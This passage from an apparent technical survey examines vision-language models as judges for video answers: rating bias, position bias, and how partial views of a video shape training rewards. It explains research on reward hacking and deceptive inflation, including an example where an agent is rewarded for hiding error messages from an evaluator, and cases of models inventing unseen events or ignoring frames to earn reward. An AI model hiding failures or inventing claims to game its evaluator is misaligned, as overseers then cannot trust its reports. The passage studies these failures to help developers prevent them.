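Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had five models answer questions about short videos, then asked video judges to rate the answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o debate each answer using a reference answer instead of the video. The main test set, CVRR-ES, has 2,400 questions on 217 videos that average 22 seconds, so missing frames were a smaller problem than in most cases discussed so far.

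Two of the judges, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, gave average ratings close to 4 almost regardless of the question or the model that answered it. On a second dataset, 3,917 of Video-LLaVA's 4,000 ratings were exactly 4. The debaters usually gave much lower ratings.

Questions in one category are about people, objects and actions that aren't in the video, such as how some children interact with flowers when there are no children or flowers. A good answer says so instead of making up a scene. The table shows the average ratings of two of the answering models on these questions.

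| Judge | Evidence | LLaMA-VID's answers | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | video | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| InternVL2 | video | 3.12 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | video | 1.92 | 3.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | reference answer | 1.17 | 3.74 |
| Debate | reference answer | 1.17 | 2.79 |

Both judges with a reference answer rated GPT-4o mini far above LLaMA-VID, and so did GPT-4o when given the video. InternVL2 rated the two almost equally, and Video-LLaVA rated LLaMA-VID higher. A developer who turned Video-LLaVA's ratings into preference pairs would get mostly ties, and some of the remaining labels would mark an answer that describes invented scenes as the better one.

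These results show that Video-LLaVA was a poor judge, but not that it relied on wording. A judge that gives everything a 4 responds to neither the video nor the text. No people checked the debate's ratings, so they aren't a perfect standard. GPT-3.5 had the same reference answers and rated GPT-4o mini's answers almost a point higher than the debaters did, so some of the debate's severity came from the debate itself.

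Liu and Zhang measured how closely each judge agreed with the debate using weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 100 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o averaged between 23 and 60 across the eleven question categories, while Video-LLaVA stayed within three points of zero. Fine-tuning Video-LLaVA raised its agreement only slightly, and its ratings remained high. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the more lasting finding is that a model can answer questions about video and still be almost useless for rating answers.

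Combining judges didn't solve the problem. Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the video and several weaker judges' reviews of the answers, then asked it for a final rating. GPT-4o's average agreement with the debate across the eleven categories fell from about 41 to 23, evidently because the weaker judges' inflated reviews swayed it.

The researchers then let GPT-4o read only the reviews of judges that had agreed with the debate in that category. They conclude that this brought no substantial improvement, which seems too pessimistic. In five categories, the published averages are identical for the full and selected panels, so selection apparently changed nothing there. In the other six, it raised agreement by 6 to 17 points, most of the way back to the level of GPT-4o alone. The selected panel still wasn't better than GPT-4o alone, which also costs less.

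### When the answers change places

Position bias is a separate weakness, because the order of two answers has nothing to do with the video or the wording. Wei and colleagues measure it as the difference between how often a judge prefers the first answer and how often it prefers the second, over repeated votes in random order:

    position bias = |P(prefers first) − P(prefers second)|

With eight votes per pair, the bias toward one answer position was 20.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 40.1 for MiMo-VL, an open-weight model. Over all votes together, a value of 40 would mean choosing one position 70% of the time and the other 30%. Training seems to reduce the bias, which was 22.2 for VideoGRM, compared with 31.8 for the model it started from.

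The values were higher with two votes per pair, at 24.9 for GPT-5.2 and 52.0 for MiMo-VL. This is odd, because the number of votes can't change a judge's tendency in any single vote. One explanation is that the researchers calculated the difference for each pair and then averaged the results. With two votes, a pair can only score 0 or 100, so chance alone produces large values. If so, some of the 20.1 and 40.1 may also be noise.

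Accuracy rose with the number of votes, from 52.8% to 62.9% for GPT-5.2, but part of the gain comes from counting ties as errors. Random guessing scored this way would rise from 25% accuracy with two votes to 36% with eight.

Islam and Song instead ran their test twice, swapping the positions of the two answers the second time. The table shows the results for four judges as percentages of the 630 pairs.

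| Judge | Right both times | Wrong both times | Verdict reversed | Chose the first answer, original / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 67.8 | 17.4 | 14.8 | 49.5 / 58.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 65.2 | 13.2 | 21.6 | 57.9 / 61.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 37.3 | 15.2 | 47.5 | 67.8 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 35.1 | 15.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 / 68.4 |

The two weaker judges reversed their verdict on about half of the pairs. Choosing at random would also do this, so the reversals alone don't prove position bias. But both judges chose whichever answer came first about 70% of the time (last column), which does prove it. Human annotators showed no such preference.

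All four judges were wrong in both orders on 13% to 17% of pairs, so the stronger judges were better mainly because their verdicts were more stable. A developer could therefore improve a weak judge's labels by keeping only the pairs on which both orders give the same verdict. For Gemma, this would discard half the pairs and raise the share of correct labels from about 60% to 69%. By the earlier rule for random errors, 1,000 of its unfiltered labels are about as useful as 38 clean ones, and the 508 left after filtering are about as useful as 74. The remaining errors occur in both orders, though, so they are less likely to be random.

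Voting corrects errors that depend on chance or on the order of the answers. In an invented example, a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, or 65% on average. Eight votes, four in each order, would give the right answer 73% of the time, the wrong one 6% and a tie 20%. The developer could settle the ties with more votes or drop those pairs.

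Majority voting can't correct an error that the judge makes in both orders, such as preferring the more careful-sounding answer whatever the footage shows. Eight votes for that answer only make the error look more certain. If every vote uses the same frames, voting can't supply a missing frame either. Shifting the frames slightly for each vote would help the judge see more of the video, but the majority could then override what the extra frames showed. If eight votes on the socket repair each used 180 frames, shifted by 2.5 seconds from one vote to the next, there would be an 80% chance that one of them included the two seconds at the breaker. The other seven would lack that evidence and could outvote it.

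Developers can also counter position bias during training. Waheed and colleagues randomised the order of answers in both training and evaluation, which keeps a judge from learning that the better answer usually comes first, but a single verdict can still depend on the order. Scoring each answer separately removes position bias, but it doesn't make a judge use the video. The image reward models that barely needed the pictures all scored answers this way.

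### Judging the same pairs with five different views

A developer could find out what a judge relies on by changing only its view of the video and keeping the pairs fixed. The test needs a few hundred pairs for which people have marked the deciding segment. The judge compares each pair in both orders under five conditions:

1. It receives the question and the answers but no video. This is the blind control.
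2. It receives a different video of a similar kind, such as another electrician's socket repair.
3. It receives its normal view.
4. It receives its normal view without any frames from the deciding segment.
5. It receives its normal view with clear frames from the deciding segment added.

All four conditions that include video should have the same number of frames, so that input length doesn't affect the result. If the judge also gets a transcript, the developer has to remove or replace the matching part along with the frames.

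The figures in the following table are invented. They describe two judges with the same accuracy in normal use.

| View | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 61% | 68% |
| Wrong video | 60% | 68% |
| Normal view, deciding segment removed | 66% | 69% |
| Normal view | 70% | 70% |
| Normal view, deciding segment supplied | 84% | 72% |

The score without video shows how far the judge gets on wording and general knowledge. But removing the video also makes the input unusual, which might lower the judge's accuracy for reasons unrelated to evidence. Using the wrong video avoids this problem, so the difference between the scores with the normal view and the wrong video better measures how much the right footage contributes. That difference is 10 points for judge A and 2 for judge B. If a judge did much worse with the wrong video than with none, it would be using the footage and being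 misled by it.

Removing the deciding segment separates the effect of the evidence from that of the rest of the video. Judge A scores 6 points more with the rest of the right video than with the wrong video, perhaps because the scene makes one answer more plausible. It gains only 4 more from the frames of the deciding segment that its normal view includes. Supplying the whole segment adds another 14 points, which is roughly the most that better sampling or search could add. The remaining 16 points are pairs that judge A gets wrong even when given the segment, or that have wrong labels.

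These scores also give the quantities in the earlier accuracy formula. Accuracy without the deciding segment is g, accuracy with it supplied is c, and the share of pairs for which the normal view contains the evidence follows from them:

    h = (normal − removed) / (supplied − removed)

For judge A, h is 4/18, or about 22%. The developer should improve what this judge sees of the video. For judge B, supplying the evidence adds only 2 points, so money spent on frames or search would be wasted until training makes the judge use them. Judge B's h would be one third, but this estimate is unreliable because the differences are so small.

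Islam and Song have published results for rough equivalents of three of these conditions. Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 61.7% with frames spread over 100 hours, 67.5% with retrieved frames, and 73.6% when the search covered only the two relevant segments. The spread-out frames almost never show the deciding moment. Better search would thus raise this judge's score by at least 6 points. The gain may be larger, since even the narrowest search could miss the deciding moment. The judge's transcript also changed with the frames, so the gains don't come from the pictures alone.

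A difference of a few points in accuracy can be meaningful when every condition uses the same pairs. If giving the judge a new view of the video corrects 60 of 630 verdicts and makes 35 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If each condition used a separate set of 630 pairs, the margin would be about 5 points, and a 4-point gain could easily be chance.

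A high score without video doesn't always mean the judge is flawed. A good judge should reject an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question, whatever the footage shows. Developers can exclude such cases by finding two videos for which the same two answers have opposite labels, so that the better answer for one video is the worse answer for the other. For the socket repair, they would need one recording in which the electrician cuts the power and another in which she doesn't. A judge that relies only on wording picks the same answer for both videos, so it is right for only one of them and scores 50%.

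## What a model learns from a judge with a partial view

A single wrong verdict does little harm, but training can turn a repeated mistake into a habit. The DPO loss shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a judge comparing two answers to a question picks the first with probability P. On average, the loss is lowest when training has changed the policy's log odds of writing the first answer instead of the second by

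    log( P / (1 − P) ) / β

At β = 0.1, the value used for LLaVA-Hound, a judge that picks the first of two answers 55% of the time multiplies the policy's odds of writing that answer rather than the other by about 7.4. A policy that was initially equally likely to write either answer would end up writing the first 88% of the time. Training usually stops well before this point, but it moves the policy in that direction. A judge's slight preference for true or invented claims can therefore have a large effect on how reliable the policy becomes.

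### Looking better than it is

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. In their model, an evaluator uses the visible part to form a belief about what happened, then tends to prefer the course of events with the higher expected value under that belief.

Let G be the true value of a course of events and G_obs the value the evaluator expects from the visible part. The two possible errors are

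    overestimation  = max(0, G_obs − G)
    underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

For a policy π, J(π) is the average of G over everything the policy does, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, so training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this policy can go wrong compared with the truly best policy, neither of which requires intent. It shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more and J_obs is higher. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less but J is lower, which means that making a good impression lowers the policy's actual performance.

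Their main theorem says that if the policy with the highest J_obs isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

    J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy. Its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must therefore be larger, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

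In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent gets 1 point for the drivers and 10 for a working CUDA installation. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt, or 6 if it hides the error message. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried.

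If the installation succeeds half the time, attempting it with errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator also values it at 3.5. Attempting it with errors hidden is worth only 3.0, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, so training reinforces hiding errors. This changes only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a log with no errors conceals a failure.

Too much suspicion can instead train the agent to make attempts it should skip. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. The evaluator values an open attempt at its true worth of −2.5, so training favours the attempt. In small simulations, the agent that hid errors switched to open installation at the predicted level of suspicion.

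The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that evaluators' choices follow the model exactly. It doesn't give the size of the loss. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about what it was likely to have done. They extend the argument to DPO, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

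Developers who know what the evaluator believes can correct for those beliefs. In three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, this correction led to the best policy. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the missing values.

There is some evidence of the same problem in text models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

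### From a log to a video answer

Lang and colleagues don't discuss video, so applying their framework to answers about video goes beyond their paper. The full video and the answer correspond to the agent's actions, and the frames the judge sees, together with the same answer, correspond to the log.

Suppose an answer says that the electrician in a video tested the wires with a voltage tester, but she didn't. If none of the judge's frames shows what she did at that moment, the judge may credit the claim. Training a model on such verdicts would produce deceptive inflation.

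A judge that gives low scores to claims it can't confirm in its frames would lead to overjustification. A policy that correctly reports the two seconds at the breaker would get a lower reward than one that describes the grey panel and the ladder, which appear in many frames. The policy would learn to describe those objects and leave out the breaker. The person asking about safety would then learn less from the answer, even though the judge could check more of it.

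The comparison is inexact because the software agent sees everything that happens and can change the log, while a video policy often works from sampled frames and can't change the frames the judge sees. The policy may report a false event because it misread a frame. But the reward is the same whether the policy misread the video or had no evidence, so training reinforces the claim in both cases. The identity behind the theorem still holds if we compare only policies that receive the same frames.

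### When an invented event pays

In an invented example, a judge receives 180 frames from the hour-long socket repair and gives one point for each event an answer describes. A cautious answer describes two events that the frames clearly show, so it earns 2 points. Another adds that the electrician checked the wires with a voltage tester. In fact, she touched them with a screwdriver for three seconds, and only a frame from those three seconds would contradict the claim. The judge has such a frame 15% of the time. If it does, it gives no credit for the claim and subtracts a penalty of k points:

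    cautious answer = 2
    invented event  = 2 + 0.85 − 0.15·k

Without a penalty, inventing the event raises the expected reward to 2.85. A penalty of 1 point lowers that only to 2.70. To remove the advantage, the penalty must reach 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 points. If the moment that would expose the claim lasts half a second, the judge sees a frame of it only 2.5% of the time, and the penalty must reach 39 points.

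Even a penalty of 5.7 points wouldn't stop every guess. A policy that is right half the time about a three-second event gains from guessing until the penalty reaches about 12.3. But large penalties also discourage true claims if the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a true claim still earns about 0.67 points on average with a penalty of 5.7. With a penalty of 39, it loses a point on average, so the policy would do better to leave it out.

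A "cannot tell" rule works better. The judge gives credit only if its frames support a claim, and neither rewards nor punishes a claim that it can't check. If it follows the rule for a share w of the claims it can't check and gives the others full credit, the invented event changes the expected reward by

    0.85·(1 − w) − 0.15·k

The next table gives the penalty that removes the advantage. The shares in the middle rows are the rates at which three models in Feng and colleagues' test withheld an answer about the order of events. These rates may not carry over to this task.

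| Share of uncheckable claims without credit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 |
| 33% | 3.8 |
| 83% | 1.0 |
| 97% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 |

A judge that always follows the rule needs no penalty, although even a small one would make inventing events score lower than staying silent. But under the rule, a true claim about a three-second event earns credit only 15% of the time, while one about the ladder almost always does. This encourages the policy to write about lasting objects, which is the overjustification problem again. To reward true claims about brief events more often, the judge has to fetch more frames.

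*VidBridge-R1* uses a simpler rule for one of its tasks, in which a model has to infer what happens during a blacked-out part of a video. The judge gives 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for an incomplete answer without errors and 0 for an answer with any error. This rule depends on a judge that can recognise errors. If the judge catches every error, adding a detail to complete an answer raises the expected score only if the detail is more than 50% likely to be true. If it catches only 15% of errors and otherwise accepts the answer as fully correct, an answer with an invented detail earns 1.7 points on average, more than the 1 point for leaving the detail out.

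### Nine rounds of judging its own answers

*ISR-DPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter video model in nine rounds. In each round after the first, the model wrote two answers to each of about 17,000 questions, chose the better one itself and trained on its choices with DPO. The next round began with the updated model, so any bias in its choices could build up.

Answers grew longer when the model judged them from the video alone, and some of the added material was false. After nine rounds, the model answered a question about the weight of a discus by claiming that text in the video gave it as 5, 5.5 and 6 kg, but the text showed 1.5 kg. In another video, the model described a long jump as a sprint and claimed that the athlete crossed a finish line.

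Longer answers weren't always worse. One question was why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick. The correct reason, shown on screen, is that gloss is easier to touch up. After the first round, the model said only that gloss was easier to apply and less messy. After the ninth, it quoted the correct reason, then added advice about lip balm and a guess about what the video was promoting. Training seems to have added both the correct reason and the padding.

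*ISR-DPO* addresses this by also giving the judge a description of the video, which the model writes itself and revises each round. The judge then chose shorter answers, and the final model wrote shorter ones. The table shows the published accuracy averaged over seven video question-answering tests.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| After the first round | 70.2% |
| After nine rounds, no description | 75.6% |
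| New description each round | 75.8% |
| Same description in every round | 76.2% |
| Revised description each round | 77.0% |

Of the 6.8-point improvement, 5.4 points came without the remedy. Writing a new description each round added almost nothing to those 5.4 points, so the remedy's benefit seems to depend on keeping and improving the earlier description.

These tests can't show how often the model invented events. They use the LLaVA-Hound benchmark, in which a language model grades answers with the help of captions, and such a grader may not penalize padding or may even reward it. The earlier comparison with people is more direct. The description raised the judge's agreement with them from 59% to 75%, but the comparison covers only 100 questions, so 59% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

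Part of the increase may come from length. The instructions told annotators to penalise answers that wandered from the question, so a judge that preferred shorter answers would have agreed with them more often. GPT-4 preferred the final *ISR-DPO* model's answers to those of the model trained without descriptions, but it also had instructions to favour answers without unrelated sentences. *ISR-DPO* gives good evidence that the description reduced padding, but weaker evidence that it made the judge use the video more.

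### Other ways to earn the reward

*Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) calls it "temporal hacking" when a video model earns its reward from a few frames instead of following the whole video. In its opening example, the model relies on only the last two frames.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracked something similar during training. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to answer multiple-choice questions about video, with rewards from an answer key instead of a judge. At intervals, Xu tested the model on other questions, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Early in training, about 75% to 78% of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. Between roughly steps 16 and 24, the share rose to 91%, and the pattern was almost the same in a second run.

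Xu interprets this as the model learning to ignore the video. But at the end, the model answered correctly both times on 78% of the questions, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Many of these questions may not depend on frame order. A model that became better at recognising lasting objects would also change its answers less often.

Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was right and stayed the same after shuffling. With a penalty of 1, the share of unchanged answers fell to 67% and accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. With a penalty of 2, the share of unchanged answers fell to 48% and accuracy to 55%. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut.

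The reward formula suggests another explanation. A right answer in the correct format earns 1 point, which a penalty of 1 reduces to 0, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1. The model therefore earned more by being wrong on questions where frame order doesn't matter. The penalty was meant to prevent reward hacking, but it may have caused a new case of it that accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

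The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Xu introduced it before the sharp rise and trained for 50 more steps, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%. The share stayed between about 78% and 88% when the penalty was introduced after the behavior was established. This result covers only one model and one type of penalty, but it gives developers a reason to test for shortcuts early in training.

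Captioning models are the clearest example of padding with true statements. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* gives half credit for supported claims missing from the reference, but limits that credit because the captioner could otherwise raise its coverage score by adding many correct but redundant details. Suppose a reference contains ten claims and a caption matches six, for a coverage score of 0.60. Forty extra details would raise the score to 0.87 without the limit, but only to 0.67 with it. *CapRL++* (2026) similarly uses a length penalty, because longer captions are more likely to contain the answers to the questions used for scoring.

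Checking claims one at a time also made captions more accurate. In a test that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, precision was 31.4% before reinforcement learning and 36.5% after training on a single score for the whole caption. It reached 42.0% with separate claim checks and 48.2% when adjusted credit was added. Recall fell from 38.8% to 36.3%, so the final model missed slightly more of the reference events.

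The checks have to be reliable, though. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. A large vision-language model classified which answers exploited the reward. For the smallest model, 42.6% of answers did so when the reward was based only on the form of the output. Matching keywords from a reference answer reduced this to 25.5%. Adding a check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because the check looked for keywords that a model could include without using the picture. The same thing happened at all four model sizes.

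When a vision-language model replaced a keyword list as the evidence checker, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task also changed, to questions about charts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the better checker caused the improvement. The drop is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a bonus for unverified detail rewards the policy for inventing detail.

There is still little evidence that partial views are the cause. *ISR-DPO* didn't vary how many frames its judge received, Xu's rewards came from an answer key, and Yao and colleagues used still images. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one with a judge that sees sparse frames and one with a judge that also sees the deciding evidence. People who had watched the full videos would then count the false events in each copy's answers.

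### Why an imperfect judge can still help

LLaVA-Hound and VLM-RLAIF both reported better answers after training on flawed labels. In the *ISR-DPO* experiments, even the model that judged without a description improved, although its verdicts matched people's only slightly more often than chance. Wei and colleagues' judges also selected better answers from sets of eight. A judge that is often wrong can still improve a policy if it is right more often than wrong on the kinds of claims that training changes and its random errors average out.

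*VCap* argues, more ambitiously, that an incomplete reference can guide a captioner to write better captions than the reference itself. Its judge uses the reference only to determine which facts to check. Where a new caption omits or contradicts something in the reference, the judge checks the picture or video to decide which is right.

Suppose a video contains 100 facts and the reference covers a random 20 of them. If a caption makes one false claim, there is an 80% chance that the reference doesn't cover it. With five false claims, the chance that the reference covers none of them falls to about 32%, or about 7% if the reference covers 40 facts. In this example, each additional error lowers the expected reward and each additional correct fact raises it, provided the caption already has at least as many correct facts as the reference. The complete and correct caption is therefore the best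 one whatever the size of the reference, though a shorter reference weakens the incentive to produce it.

This depends on the reference covering a random selection of facts. If it lists lasting objects and omits brief events, the judge never catches a false claim about a brief event, however many captions the policy writes. Judging from evenly spaced frames has the same weakness. Even if the frames fall at random moments, a half-second event is much harder to check than a ladder that stands in view for six minutes. Sampling different frames for each verdict gives the judge some chance of catching each kind of error, though the chances remain unequal.

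*VCap*'s results on video show both effects. Training raised the share of test questions that the captions answered from 71.7% to 83.6%, and the share they answered correctly from 63.3% to 72.2%. But among the questions the captions answered, the share they got wrong also rose, from 11.8% to 13.7%, so overall they gained about one wrong answer for every three right ones.

Yao and colleagues found similarly mixed results on still images. When they trained their largest model with the reward based on matching keywords from a reference answer, its answers improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but 26.4% of them were worse than before reinforcement learning.
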